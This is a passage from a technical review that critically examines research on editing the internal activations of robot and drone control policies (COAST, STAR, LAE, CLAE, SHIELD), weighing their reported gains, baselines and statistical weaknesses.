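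On every LIBERO-10 task, the "unedited" results match the successes in the 15 fitting runs, as they do for π0-FAST on the ten MetaWorld tasks. Miao and colleagues seem to have reused the fitting runs as the baseline, so the runs with and without the filter may not have started from the same situations.

A more serious problem is how they chose the settings. COAST needs a layer, an aperture and a strength for each task, and the full grid on LIBERO-10 has 240 combinations, including the choice of version. According to the appendix, they chose the settings using only the fitting runs, but according to the captions of the MetaWorld tables, each entry is the best success rate over a sweep of settings. Reporting the best rate would inflate the results. If steering did nothing on a task with a true success rate of 50 per cent, the best of nine settings with 15 runs each would still average 69 per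 cent. The mean-difference and SAE methods had only four settings each, which gave them fewer chances of a high score by luck.

The mean-difference vector may also have been too weak, since its length was at most 1. If the 1,024 numbers in an activation are typically around 1 in size, the activation has a length of about 32, so the vector is at most about 3 per cent as long. A filter at β = 0.1 removes up to 10 per cent of the activation.

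Fifteen runs are enough to fit the filter, but choosing its strength takes further runs with the filter on. Miao and colleagues offer a shortcut for choosing the layer and aperture from the matrices alone. On LIBERO-10, it leaves 18 combinations to try and achieves 92 per cent of the best success rate. They state a minimum of three successes and three failures per task, but report results for one LIBERO task with one success and another with two.

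The best control experiment uses a filter with the same weights but random directions. Since COAST shrinks nearly everything, this random filter comes close to shrinking the whole activation. With GR00T on RoboCasa, it averaged 58 per cent, compared with 59 for the unedited policy and 75 for the global version of COAST, which supports the claim that the directions matter.

The MetaWorld results are less clear. Across 26 tasks, the random filter averaged 55 per cent success, slightly below the baseline, and Miao and colleagues conclude that an arbitrary filter does not help. But on the ten tasks they list individually, success averaged 36 per cent with no filter, 61 per cent with the random filter and 79 per cent with COAST. The random filter achieved more than half of COAST's gain on these tasks, so it must have done much worse than the baseline on the other 16. Most of the listed tasks had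 unusually low baselines, so part of the improvement may be regression to the mean, in which a policy that was unlucky in 15 runs does better in the next 15 without any intervention. The same effect would inflate COAST's gains on low-baseline tasks.

Together, the RoboCasa control and the real-robot trials make it likely that COAST has a useful effect, but the size of that effect is much less certain than it appears from the main table.

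### Always on, one task at a time

COAST has no monitor, so its filter acts at every denoising step of every prediction, including in runs that would have succeeded anyway. It can therefore cause failures as well as prevent them, and the change in average success rate shows only the net effect. Miao and colleagues tested the success-only version on 18 MetaWorld tasks with an average baseline success rate of 98 per cent, and found no task on which it did worse. However, they took the best of six settings for each task, which hides any harm from the other five. Another system, SHIELD, uses a gate to control its editor and uses conceptors only as training targets.

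The filter also adds time to each prediction. On an NVIDIA B200, π0.5 took 127 milliseconds without steering and 158 with COAST. Adding a vector instead of applying the filter took just as long, so nearly all the extra time comes from the software that intercepts the activation rather than the matrix multiplication.

A filter that worked on several tasks would save a lot of fitting. Miao and colleagues tried filters fitted on one task on other tasks from the same benchmark. They report that a filter from another task often does as well as one fitted on the task itself, but their table of results can't be right as labelled. For example, it lists a gain of 67 points on a task with a baseline of 80 per cent. Every number becomes possible if the table's source and target tasks are swapped. Even then, the table shows only the two best combinations in each row, which is little evidence of how well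 a filter chosen in advance would do.

Miao and colleagues attribute the transfer to ways of failing that tasks share. The abstract describes failures as similar across tasks and successes as specific to each task. The section on transfer first describes the opposite pattern, with successful activations clustering together across tasks and failed ones spreading into separate regions, but then draws the same conclusion as the abstract. More direct evidence is that transfer worked better when the failure conceptors of the two tasks overlapped more (r = 0.30 on LIBERO and 0.49 on RoboCasa), while overlap between successes had no such relation to the gain. But if successes look much the same on all tasks, their overlap hardly varies, so a correlation with the gain would be hard to detect even if shared successes contributed to the transfer.

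Work on language models offers only limited support for the AND-NOT step. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026), which shares authors with the COAST paper, found that AND-NOT works when concepts overlap little. Its concepts overlapped by 0.18 to 0.38, whereas success and failure on LIBERO-10 overlap by 0.67 to 0.96, depending on the aperture. The two papers may measure overlap differently.

### STAR

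In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose an edit that needs no recorded successes or failures. They first tested how much a policy's activations depend on the object it is supposed to handle. They covered the object in the camera image with the image's average colour and measured how much each layer's activation changed, relative to the activation's length. In π0.5, this "object awareness" rises through the middle layers and then drops towards the output. STAR is meant to carry the information about the object into the late layers.

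Each layer k of a transformer adds an update dₖ to the activation it receives, so hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + dₖ. STAR leaves the first two thirds of the layers alone. In the last third, it replaces each update with a running average over layers:

mₖ = γmₖ₋₁ + (1 − γ)dₖ,  hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + mₖ

Suppose γ = 0.4 and the average along some direction starts at 1. If the next layer adds nothing in that direction, STAR still adds 0.4. If the next layer adds −1 to cancel the earlier update, STAR adds 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so most of the cancellation is lost. The method therefore relies on late layers losing useful information more often than they correct mistakes.

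The strength γ depends on proprioception, the robot's measurements of its own position and movement. It rises when the robot moves steadily in one direction and falls when the movement changes abruptly or the gripper rotates, because the robot may then be grasping or placing something. For π0.5, γ ranges from 0.25 to 0.55. STAR therefore always intervenes, as COAST does, but more weakly during delicate movements.

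With STAR, object awareness at the last layer of π0.5 rose by about 55 per cent, from 0.056 to 0.087. Sensitivity to covering an irrelevant part of the image also rose, by about 40 per cent, so much of the change is not specific to the object. Zhao and colleagues provide more convincing evidence by calculating which pixels most influence the predicted action. The share of these pixels belonging to the object increased under all five kinds of test conditions.

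| Policy and benchmark | Unedited | STAR |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5, SimplerEnv | 41.0% | 46.3% |
| OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | 30.3% | 36.0% |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO-PRO | 40.3% | 43.2% |
| π0.5, LIBERO-PRO | 48.2% | 50.1% |

The average gain is 4.0 points. LIBERO-PRO alters the instructions, objects, positions, goals or surroundings of LIBERO tasks. For π0.5, the whole gain comes from the runs with altered goals, where success rose from 6.8 to 18.8 per cent (from 34 to 94 of 500 runs). This large increase fits the idea that STAR makes the policy attend more to the scene. In the other four conditions, success fell by half a point on average.

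The OpenVLA result is more fragile. About two thirds of its gain comes from three drawer tasks, whose percentages are multiples of 1/27. If each task has 27 starting situations, that is five more successes out of 81. Small changes to the method also remove most or all of the benefit. A fixed γ gave 30.3 to 31.6 per cent, and dropping any one of the four motion measurements gave 30.1 to 31.7, all close to the unedited policy. Narrowing the range of γ from 0.25–0.55 to 0.35–0.55 gave 28.9. Zhao and colleagues conclude that every part is necessary, but their settings may just happen to suit these test runs, especially since they used different ones for each combination of policy and benchmark.

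On a real robot arm, π0.5 put a pear in a bowl in 17 of 40 trials without STAR and 19 of 40 with it, a difference too small to show an effect.

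## Learned editors for drone navigation policies

Most of the edits so far use a formula based on a vector, probe or matrix fitted to recorded activations. Das and colleagues instead train a small network to compute the edit, and they have done this twice for the same kind of drone policy. Latent Activation Editing (LAE), from 2025, aims to prevent collisions. Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing (CLAE), from 2026, makes the drones perform tasks they weren't trained on, such as flying in a square formation.

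Drones are convenient for testing learned editors because crashes in simulation don't damage hardware. *QuadSwarm* (Huang, Batra and colleagues, 2023) describes the simulator both systems use. It produces over 62,000 samples a second for eight drones on a 16-core processor. At that speed, a billion steps, about as many as the base policy was trained on, take four and a half hours. A hundred rollouts on a real robot arm can take nearly as long.

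### How LAE works

LAE has a classifier and an editor. The classifier, a network with 64 hidden units, learns to separate unsafe activations from safe ones. An activation counts as unsafe if a collision follows within H steps, a labelling rule that some failure monitors also use. Das and colleagues set H to 250, and the drones compute 100 actions a second, so the unsafe period starts 2.5 seconds before the crash.

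The editor is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a compact kind of recurrent network. It receives three successive unsafe activations and predicts the activation ten steps later, on the way to the crash. Training it is ordinary regression on recorded flights. If z is the recorded activation and ẑ the prediction, the standard loss for such a predictor is the average of

‖ẑₜ₊₁₀ − zₜ₊₁₀‖²

over the unsafe stretches of the recordings. Nothing in this loss refers to thrust, collisions or goals. The editor learns how activations develop before a crash, and its training involves no edited flights.

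Once the classifier has flagged three activations in a row, the module overwrites the numbers for neighbours and obstacles with the GRU's prediction and keeps the current numbers for the drone's own motion. The remaining layers then compute the rotor thrusts.

Ten steps last a tenth of a second, in which a drone flying at 1 m/s covers 10 cm. *Collision Avoidance and Navigation for a Quadrotor Swarm* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the drone's radius as 5 cm and the spacing of its 3 × 3 grid of obstacle distances as 10 cm. At this speed, the edit therefore makes an obstacle appear about one grid cell closer than it is, and the frozen policy swerves as it would at that distance. This can only work if the base policy can already dodge obstacles but starts too late.

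### Fewer collisions, but few extra arrivals

Das and colleagues tested LAE on 2,600 simulated configurations of start positions, goals and obstacles, chosen so that the base policy collides in every one. LAE reduced total collisions from 5,623 to 583, or by 89.6 per cent. The average configuration had 1.94 fewer collisions (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86 to 2.01). With LAE, 2,175 configurations had no collisions (83.7 per cent, although the paper prints 82.7). The average success rate improved much less, from 0.58 to 0.64.

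Many drones neither collide nor reach their goal. If each configuration has eight drones, the standard number in the base policy's own tests, there were 20,800 drones in all. The 583 remaining collisions involved at most two drones each, so at most 1,166 drones (5.6 per cent) collided. But 36 per cent of the drones did not succeed, so at least 30 per cent avoided every collision and still missed their goal. In Huang and colleagues' ordinary test runs, the success rate was about 0.95 and the collision rate about 0.05, so nearly every drone that avoided collisions also reached its goal.

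Whether LAE caused this by making the drones too cautious to get past obstacles depends on how success is defined. Huang and colleagues count a drone as successful only if it reaches its goal without a collision. If LAE's success rate follows the same rule, collisions could explain all of the base policy's failures, in which case LAE made many of the drones that would have crashed stop short of their goals instead.

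The success rate probably counts arrivals regardless of collisions. A failed alternative editor caused 37,749 collisions, almost seven times as many as the base policy, yet its success rate was 0.59, which would be strange if a single collision disqualified a drone. A collision typically lasts only one or two of the 1,500 steps in a run, and the drone can often fly on afterwards. If arrivals are counted this way, 42 per cent of the drones were already missing their goals under the base policy, and LAE did little to reduce that share.

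I think the second reading is more likely, but Das and colleagues could have settled the question by counting the drones that neither collided nor reached their goal. The test is strong evidence that LAE prevents collisions, but only weak evidence that it helps drones reach their goals.

### Other editors and other settings

Das and colleagues also tried six other editors on the same configurations, counting a transformer version of their own predictor:

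| Editor | Collisions | Configurations without collisions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,623 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Autoencoder | 37,749 | 215 | 0.59 |
| UMAP projection | 3,766 | 491 | 0.59 |
| Barlow Twins projection | 3,355 | 919 | 0.61 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2,896 | 1,320 | 0.62 |
| Nearest stored activation | 2,678 | 1,307 | 0.61 |
| Transformer predictor | 612 | 2,062 | 0.63 |
| GRU predictor (LAE) | 583 | 2,175 | 0.64 |

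The nearest-activation editor, the crudest version of the same idea, replaces an unsafe activation with a similar one stored from a flight that was about to crash. This halves the number of collisions, so exaggerating the danger seems to help even without a trained predictor.

The autoencoder, UMAP and Barlow Twins compress the activation, which is supposed to bring it closer to a safe one. UMAP and Barlow Twins reduce collisions by 33 and 40 per cent without adding any danger signal. Part of that reduction may come simply from disturbing the flight, since the base policy collides in every configuration. LAE reduces collisions far more, but this doesn't prove that it works by exaggerating danger. A useful control would be to feed the policy its own activation from ten steps earlier, which should make obstacles appear further away. If this also prevented most collisions, that explanation would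 be wrong.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) was the hardest to use. Das and colleagues amplified or suppressed the features that correlated with unsafe behaviour. Some settings gave modest gains, but others made the drones unstable. They suspect that unsafe behaviour involves many features, and that some they steered also encoded the drone's own motion.

Leaving the motion numbers alone is essential. When the GRU overwrote all 30 numbers, collisions rose to 67,951, about 26 per configuration, and only 128 configurations had none. Editing the second 30-number activation, where the network has already mixed motion with surroundings, was worse still. This makes sense because the drone has to balance constantly. If the policy receives the tilt predicted for a tenth of a second later, it corrects a tilt that the drone doesn't have.

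The prediction distance matters almost as much. With predictions five steps ahead, 1,931 configurations were free of collisions, compared with 2,175 at ten steps. Results got worse from 15 steps on, with 60,547 collisions at 30 steps. Das and colleagues attribute this decline to predictions that depart from the activations the policy normally produces. The partial edit may add to the problem because it combines the drone's present motion with surroundings from 0.3 seconds later, a combination the policy has never had to handle.

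The results are less sensitive to the classifier's horizon H. With H = 50, or half a second, the edits often came too late and 1,124 collisions remained. With H = 100, 714 remained, and the number hardly changed between H = 150 and H = 300.

Das and colleagues chose H and the prediction distance using the same 2,600 configurations that produced their main result, so 583 is somewhat optimistic. This choice can't explain a drop from 5,623 to 583, but they could have simulated a new set of configurations in minutes.

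### Noise and real flights

The main tests ran in a deterministic simulator, where the same start always leads to the same flight. Das and colleagues then ran each of the 2,600 configurations ten times with randomness added, and again found far fewer collisions and a slightly higher success rate.

LAE then ran on real Crazyflie drones without further training. The classifier has about 2,000 parameters and the GRU about 7,000. Together they take up less than 40 kilobytes and add less than a millisecond per step, so the drone's own microcontroller can run them along with the policy. The drones estimated their positions by optical flow and sent them to each other by radio. The system had the obstacles' positions in advance, so the drones didn't have to detect them.

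In one demonstration, four drones crossed an area with cylindrical obstacles from two sides, and one hit an obstacle under the base policy. In another, the drones came from all four sides and had to swap places, and three collided under the base policy. With LAE, all of them reached their goals without a collision in both demonstrations. Das and colleagues give no number of trials or collision rate, so these flights show that the module runs on the hardware and transfers from simulation at least some of the time, but not how much safer it makes a real drone.

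### CLAE: a second policy that adjusts the first

LAE makes a drone react earlier to something it already avoids. Predicting crashes doesn't help a drone hold its position in a square formation, because the base policy has no formation-keeping behavior to trigger. CLAE therefore trains a second policy, the steering policy, whose actions are edits to the base policy's activations.

Das and colleagues first train an SAE on the base policy's 30-number activations. They then check which features correlate with measurements from recorded runs, such as the drone's velocity or the spacing within a group, and keep the ones for which this is stable across different parts of the data. At each step, the steering policy outputs a gain m and an offset c for each selected feature ℓ:

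ℓ′ = mℓ + c

The SAE then converts all the features, edited and unedited, back into a 30-number activation for the rest of the policy. If a feature has the value 0.4, a gain of 2 and an offset of 0.05 change it to 0.85. If its value is 0, only the offset can change it.

Gains stay between 0.5 and 10, and offsets between −0.1 and 0.1. These limits apply to each feature separately, so they don't guarantee that the whole activation resembles any seen in training. Das and colleagues describe the edits as small, which is true of the offsets, but a tenfold gain on an active feature is a large change.

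The steering policy reads the selected features, their recent history and its own previous edit. It also receives task information, which for velocity control includes the difference between the drone's velocity and a reference velocity v\*. For formation flying, it includes the relative positions and velocities of three teammates, whereas the base policy only receives information about its two nearest neighbours, whichever group they belong to. CLAE therefore brings new information into the control loop, in addition to reading and adjusting what the base policy already represents.

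Das and colleagues train the steering policy by reinforcement learning in the simulator, with the base policy and the SAE frozen. The reward at each step has the form

r = r_task + 2 r_stab − 50 C,

where r_stab rewards stable flight and C registers a collision. For velocity control, r_task is −2 times the velocity error, added up over the three axes. For formation flying, it penalises deviations from the square and distance from the goal. Unlike LAE's editor, the steering policy learns from what its own edits do to the flight.

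### Velocity and formation

Das and colleagues tested each method on 1,000 configurations per task. For each group of four drones, they compared the six horizontal distances between drones with those of a perfect square. Formation error is the average relative deviation, so an error of 0.28 means the distances are off by 28 per cent on average. A run counts as collision-free if no drone collides with anything. The success rate is the share of drones that end within 0.8 m of their goal without colliding.

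| Method | Velocity error (m/s) | Collision-free | Success | Formation error | Collision-free | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.322 | 99.0% | 0.888 | 0.280 | 99.5% | 0.997 |
| Action residual | 0.269 | 87.7% | 0.001 | 0.247 | 94.6% | 0.944 |
| Constant SAE edit | 0.305 | 99.0% | 0.882 | 0.466 | 22.3% | 0.000 |
| Linear-probe edit | 0.294 | 99.0% | 0.836 | 0.315 | 95.8% | 0.972 |
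| Gains only | 0.318 | 98.8% | 0.861 | 0.276 | 99.2% | 0.989 |
| Offsets only | 0.129 | 80.6% | 0.857 | 0.096 | 76.4% | 0.814 |
| CLAE | 0.085 | 98.7% | 0.899 | 0.086 | 98.5% | 0.994 |

CLAE reduced the velocity error by a factor of 3.8 and the formation error by a factor of 3.3, with almost no loss of safety or success. In a third task, it cut the drones' exposure to surveillance cameras by about two thirds, and 96.5 per cent of runs had no collisions.

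The paper defines velocity error as an average over the three axes, but its velocity figures don't quite match this definition. The errors it lists for each axis average 0.194 for the base policy and 0.057 for CLAE. The conclusion still holds, since this is a 3.4-fold reduction in error.

The constant SAE edit follows Swann and colleagues, and the linear-probe edit is the least-norm method of Buurmeijer and colleagues. Both barely improve velocity tracking and make the formation worse. This is unsurprising for the constant edit, since a drone too far to the left of its teammates needs the opposite correction from one too far to the right. The probe edit varies with the state, but someone has to choose the quantity it changes, and it is fitted without checking whether changing that quantity brings the drones into a square.

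The comparison between gains and offsets is more puzzling. Offsets account for nearly all the improvement on both tasks, and gains alone achieve almost none, yet offsets without gains cause many collisions. The reward may partly explain this. In the velocity task, the base policy's errors on the three axes add up to 0.58 m/s, which incurs a penalty of about 1.2 points per step. The offsets-only version reduces this penalty to about 0.5 points. Over a run of 1,500 steps, it gains roughly 1,000 points before any discounting of later rewards, while a collision that registers for a single step loses 50. Under this reward, better tracking can outweigh the penalty for occasional crashes.

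But CLAE has the same reward and rarely crashes, so the gains must help it avoid crashes. In these two tasks, the steering policy receives no obstacle distances. Multiplying a feature that already responds to obstacles could be an easy way to preserve the base policy's avoidance while the offsets change the drone's course. Das and colleagues didn't test this, but they could by checking whether the learned gains rise near obstacles.

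### Is it better than changing the actions or the weights?

The action residual is the most important comparison in the table because it needs no access to activations. It learns a bounded correction to the rotor thrusts, with the same inputs, reward, learning algorithm and number of simulated steps as CLAE. It did much worse than CLAE on both tasks. In the velocity task, its drones ended an average of 3.17 m from their goals, and almost none succeeded. This result is plausible because a thrust correction has to deal directly with tilting and balancing the drone, while CLAE can leave that to the frozen layers.

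The comparison between CLAE and a residual controller is also fragile, because the results depend heavily on the learning method. CLAE's steering policy draws its gains and offsets from beta distributions, which have built-in upper and lower limits. When Das and colleagues used a Gaussian distribution instead, formation error rose to 0.761 and only 2.6 per cent of runs were collision-free. With a Gaussian squeezed into the same limits, the error was 3.276 and every run had a collision. Two of the three versions of CLAE failed, so a residual controller may fail for similar reasons. Showing that activations are the better place to intervene would require a comparable search over training set-ups for the residual controller.

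Das and colleagues also changed the weights directly by fine-tuning the base policy on the formation reward for the same number of steps. The fine-tuned policy had a formation error of 0.199, a collision-free rate of 93.5 per cent and a success rate of 0.890. They call this catastrophic forgetting. The policy did well early in training but then deteriorated, so its best intermediate version would have given a better result than the one in the table. A policy trained from scratch on the formation reward never learned to fly reliably in the time available.

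Another ablation removes the SAE and lets the steering policy set a gain and an offset for each of the 30 numbers. Formation error rises to 0.797, the collision-free rate falls to 66.6 per cent and the success rate falls to 0.127. Passing the activation through the SAE without editing it barely changes performance (formation error 0.284, collision-free rate 99.1 per cent, success rate 0.990), so reconstruction errors are not a problem here.

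Das and colleagues conclude that editing only a few relevant features helps. That may be right, but the ablation changes two things at once, since it gives the steering policy more numbers to control and removes the protection against disturbing the drone's balance. Editing an equally small set of randomly chosen features would show how much selecting them by correlation contributes.

The table for these ablations also appears to contain a copying error. The fine-tuned policy, the Gaussian version and the version without an SAE each have the same number listed for formation error and for distance to the goal in metres. The formation errors for the fine-tuned policy and the version without an SAE match the paper's text, so the distances are probably wrong.

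As another baseline, Das and colleagues tried to steer the drones by adjusting the starting noise of a diffusion policy. The base policy has no such noise, so they first trained a diffusion policy to imitate it, using 10,000 recorded flights of eight drones. Even before steering, the imitation was much less safe than the original, with 48.0 per cent of runs collision-free in the velocity task. Steering its noise reduced the velocity error from 0.340 to 0.298 but lowered the share of collision-free runs to 18.7 per cent. Because the imitation was so weak to begin with, this is hardly a fair test of noise steering.

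CLAE also runs on real Crazyflies, again without retraining. In the flights shown, the base policy splits the group around an obstacle and CLAE keeps it together. As with LAE, there are no trial counts or error figures for the real drones.

### Learning from activations or from outcomes

Das and colleagues never compared LAE and CLAE on the same task. The base policy in CLAE's tests was already collision-free in about 99 per cent of runs, which left almost nothing for LAE to improve. The methods differ mainly in what they learn from. LAE's editor only has to predict activations, so it needs recorded crashes but no reward function, whereas CLAE's steering policy must learn to produce good flights, which requires a simulator, a reward and a new round of training for each behaviour.

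A much simpler experiment shows why this difference matters. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained a small policy to cross a grid from start to goal by either of two routes, then tried to make it prefer one route by editing its activations. The unedited policy took the upper route with probability 0.43. Adding the mean difference between activations from upper-route and lower-route runs lowered this to 0.41, and a conceptor filter like COAST's raised it to 0.49.

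The policy's activation depends only on the current position. At the junction, runs about to go up and runs about to go down have the same activation, so the difference between them is zero. Activations differ only after the choice, on the squares along each route. A difference vector computed from whole runs therefore represents being on the upper route, and adding it at the junction may not make the policy go up.

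Poupart and colleagues avoid this by using the effect of the activation on the action. For runs recorded from the policy itself, their steering vector is the average of

(G − b) ∇ₓ log π(u | o),

where π(u | o) is the probability of the action u given the observation o, G is the reward collected from that step on, and b is a baseline such as the average reward. The gradient is the direction in which the activation would have to move to make the chosen action more likely. Good outcomes count in favour of that direction and bad outcomes against it.

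Suppose the policy scores going up as w_up·x and going down as w_down·x, and that both are equally likely at the junction. The gradient is ½(w_up − w_down) after going up and ½(w_down − w_up) after going down. If G − b is 1 for the upper route and −1 for the lower one, multiplying it by the gradient gives ½(w_up − w_down) for both runs, although x was the same in both.

This steering vector raised the probability of the upper route from 0.43 to 0.82. Reversing the preference raised the probability of the lower route from 0.57 to 0.83. Ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better, reaching 0.86 and 0.92, but the steering vector required only one recorded run per route.

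Such a contrast is sometimes useful. A successful and a failed run on a robot arm may differ well before the decisive movement, for example because the cup is in a different place. The gridworld result applies most clearly to choices that a policy makes from the same observation.

LAE also uses activations from after the point where the drone should have acted, since its editor predicts the approach to a crash. This works because the right response to an obstacle 30 cm away is roughly the policy's existing response to one 20 cm away. It would not work at the junction in the grid, because an activation from further along the upper route does not encode a move up. LAE should therefore work where the policy reacts correctly but too late, as with braking, and fail where the reaction itself is wrong.

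Policy gradient steering needs far less training than CLAE, but it produces one fixed vector, with all the difficulties of a constant edit.

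## Deciding when to intervene

An editor that can correct failures may still lower a policy's success rate if the gate applies it to runs that were going well. Suppose the base policy succeeds in a share s of its runs. With the gate and editor switched on, a share r of the runs that would have failed now succeed (the rescue rate), and a share b of the runs that would have succeeded now fail (the breakage rate). The success rate changes by

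(1 − s)r − sb.

If a policy succeeds in 86 per cent of runs (s = 0.86) and interventions make 5 per cent of those runs fail, the success rate drops by 0.86 × 0.05 = 4.3 percentage points. Only 14 per cent of runs fail without intervention, so the system has to rescue 4.3/14, or 31 per cent, of them to offset this loss. For a policy that succeeds half the time, it would have to rescue only 5 per cent of the failing runs.

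Setting the change to zero gives a break-even base success rate of r/(r + b). A system with these rates harms any policy that succeeds more often than that. Three recent papers report both rates, and the same arithmetic applies even though none of them edits activations. In *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model supervises a frozen VLA, rewords its instruction and occasionally takes over the arm. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) hands control to a stronger policy when a probe on the weaker policy's activations predicts failure. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that undoes a language agent's last action when a second model predicts that the agent will fail.

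| System | Base success | Rescue rate | Breakage rate | Change in points | Break-even base success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 57.5% | 43.5% (37 of 85) | 9.6% (11 of 115) | +13.0 | 82% |
| Chen | 7.7% | 10.1% (65 of 646) | 18.5% (10 of 54) | +7.9 | 35% |
| Vasudev and colleagues, household simulation | 10.7% | 12% | 56% | +4.7 | 18% |

All three systems help in these tests, but two of them do so only because the base policy was so poor. The rates vary between policies, so the last column is a rough guide, but it fits what happened when Vasudev and colleagues moved to question answering. Their agents succeeded in 57 to 70 per cent of those tasks without intervention. No version of the intervention raised the success rate, and one agent's rate fell by about 26 percentage points, even though the failure predictor had an AUC of 0.94.

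A high rescue rate can also be due to chance. If every run succeeded with probability 0.86 regardless of its starting state, running the unedited policy a second time would, on average, "rescue" 86 per cent of the failures and "break" 14 per cent of the successes, leaving the overall success rate unchanged.

Both rates depend on the gate as well as the editor. Let f be the share of good runs in which the gate opens, and d the probability that the edit then breaks the run. Let t be the share of failing runs in which it opens in time, and g the probability that the edit then saves the run. So b = fd and r = tg, and the system helps only if

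g/d > sf / ((1 − s)t).

At its strictest threshold, the OpenVLA monitor of Rogers and colleagues has f = 0.14 and t = 0.33. OpenVLA succeeded in about half of its runs, so an edit would do more good than harm if g were at least 0.45 times d. For a policy that succeeds in 86 per cent of runs, with the same detection rates, g would have to be at least 2.6 times d. At the loosest threshold, where the monitor catches most failures but also flags most good runs, g would have to be at least 4.5 times d for that policy.

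When d is close to zero, the gate hardly matters. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for correcting a policy when its camera images suddenly deteriorate. The gate opened in 26.5 per cent of undisturbed runs, yet success across all undisturbed runs fell only from 71.5 to 70.5 per cent. Without a gate it was 69.5 per cent, so the gate mainly saved computing time. In *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a gated correction rescued 33 runs and made 12 others fail, and leaving the correction on permanently worked about as well.

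### SHIELD: the monitor and the gate

SHIELD combines a monitor, a gate and a learned editor. Three Stanford students built it for a course and described it in their 2026 final report. The tests are small, but the students documented how successive versions of the gate went wrong.

The base policy is SmolVLA, a small open VLA with about 450 million parameters (Shukor, Aubakirova et al., 2025). The students recorded 5,117 LIBERO runs, some undisturbed and others with noisy actions, noisy joint angles, blurred images or a shifted camera. Their monitor reads six layers of the action expert over a window of steps and predicts whether a failure will follow within 30 steps. It also estimates the time left and produces a 256-number summary of the situation, which the editor uses later.

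On held-out data, the final monitor had an AUC of 0.911, about the same as a linear probe on layer 11 alone (0.921). Because dangerous steps are rare, a monitor with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. An earlier version of the monitor had an average precision of 0.46, so, averaged over thresholds, fewer than half of the steps it flagged were dangerous.

The students then calibrated the monitor, so that about 90 per cent of the steps with a score of 0.9 should really precede a failure. Their method, temperature scaling, divides the monitor's raw output ℓ by a constant T before converting it to a probability:

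p = σ(ℓ/T)

The students fitted a temperature of T = 1.58, which lowers an overconfident score of 0.95 to 0.87. This keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't make the monitor better at telling dangerous steps from safe ones. But thresholds have to be chosen differently after calibration, because a calibrated threshold of 0.90 is equivalent to an uncalibrated one of 0.97. When the students tried calibrated thresholds of 0.93 and 0.95, the gate almost never opened. Calibration also reduced the average gap between predicted and observed failure rates only slightly, from 0.070 to 0.068. It can even hurt if the fitted temperature doesn't suit the new task. Vasudev and colleagues found that temperatures from question answering suppressed useful interventions in the household simulation.

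SHIELD's gate opens when p reaches 0.90 and closes after three consecutive steps below 0.55. Using separate thresholds for opening and closing is called hysteresis. For example, suppose the scores are 0.92, 0.88, 0.91, 0.60, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.45. With a single threshold of 0.90, the gate would open, close, open and close again within four steps. SHIELD's gate opens at the first score and stays open until the seventh.

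The students arrived at this design by trial and error, and tried several other rules along the way:

| Change | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|
| Train the monitor on undisturbed successes too | False alarms in ordinary situations missing from the training data |
| Calibrate the scores | Overconfident scores that don't work as probabilities |
| Use separate thresholds for opening and closing | Rapid switching when the risk hovers near one threshold |
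| Require several high scores before opening (persistence) | Interventions that a one-step spike sets off |
| Limit the number of edited steps | Long interventions that run out the clock or disturb a recovered run |
| Wait after closing (cooldown) | Immediate reopening |
| Open only if the policy's actions are changing enough | Interventions while the policy is acting steadily |
| Open only if the edit would change the action enough | Edits with no useful effect |
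| Set a threshold for each task | Too much intervention on easy tasks or too little on hard ones |
| Close if the risk does not fall | Persisting with an edit that isn't working |

A gate that waits for changing actions would miss a common failure, in which the arm gets stuck motionless beside its target. Closing the gate when the risk does not fall is unreliable in SHIELD, because the monitor also reads layers 12 and 13, which the edit at layer 11 changes directly.

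Other gates use similar rules. *VLA-Corrector* (2026), which adds recovery instructions to the prompt of π0.5, waits for four frames to confirm an alarm and pauses for ten steps between interventions. Chen's gate blocks handovers in the first fifth of a run, limits their number, and keeps the stronger policy in control for at least 30 steps. These rules can make a gate less erratic, but they don't measure whether intervening helps.

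### SHIELD: the editor

The editor is a flow-matching model, the same kind of generator that produces action chunks. Given the monitor's summary, it generates a vector c of 48 numbers, which SHIELD converts into an edit of the 480-number activation at layer 11:

h′ = h + αUc

The columns of U are the 48 directions in which the training activations vary most, and together they account for about 95 per cent of the variance. The students built the training targets with conceptors, so that the edits would move activations associated with failure towards those of successful or recovering runs.

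These edits had an average length of about 2.0, while two control models produced edits of 0.02 and 0.08. The students conclude that the conceptor targets are necessary, but an edit's length mostly reflects the targets the model learned to reproduce, and a near-zero edit barely affects the robot. A random edit of length 2.0, applied at the same moments, would have been a fairer control.

### What happened when SHIELD controlled the robot

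Under action noise, SmolVLA succeeded in 43 of 50 runs on its own and in 38 of 50 with SHIELD's final gate. Each task had ten runs per condition.

| Task | Successes without SHIELD | Successes with SHIELD | Runs in which the gate opened | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9.5% | 18.9% |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 1.8% | 22.3% |
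| 3 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7.2% | 10.7% |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| All | 43 | 38 | 42 | 5.5% | 11.9% |

The 95 per cent intervals for the success rate are wide, at 74 to 93 per cent without SHIELD and 63 to 86 per cent with it, so chance could explain the difference. But if the paired runs started from the same states, SHIELD turned at least 7 of the 43 successes into failures, and it would have had to prevent all 7 of the original failures to make up for that.

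The results in the last two columns are worse than the students' discussion suggests. A gate that opened at random would have equal true-positive and false-positive rates. On four of the five tasks, SHIELD's gate has a higher false-positive rate than true-positive rate, despite the monitor's offline AUC of 0.91. But these rates are hard to interpret because the report doesn't define them for edited runs. On task 1, every run with SHIELD succeeded, yet the report gives a precision of 86 per cent, so the "dangerous" steps must include some that did not lead to a failed run.

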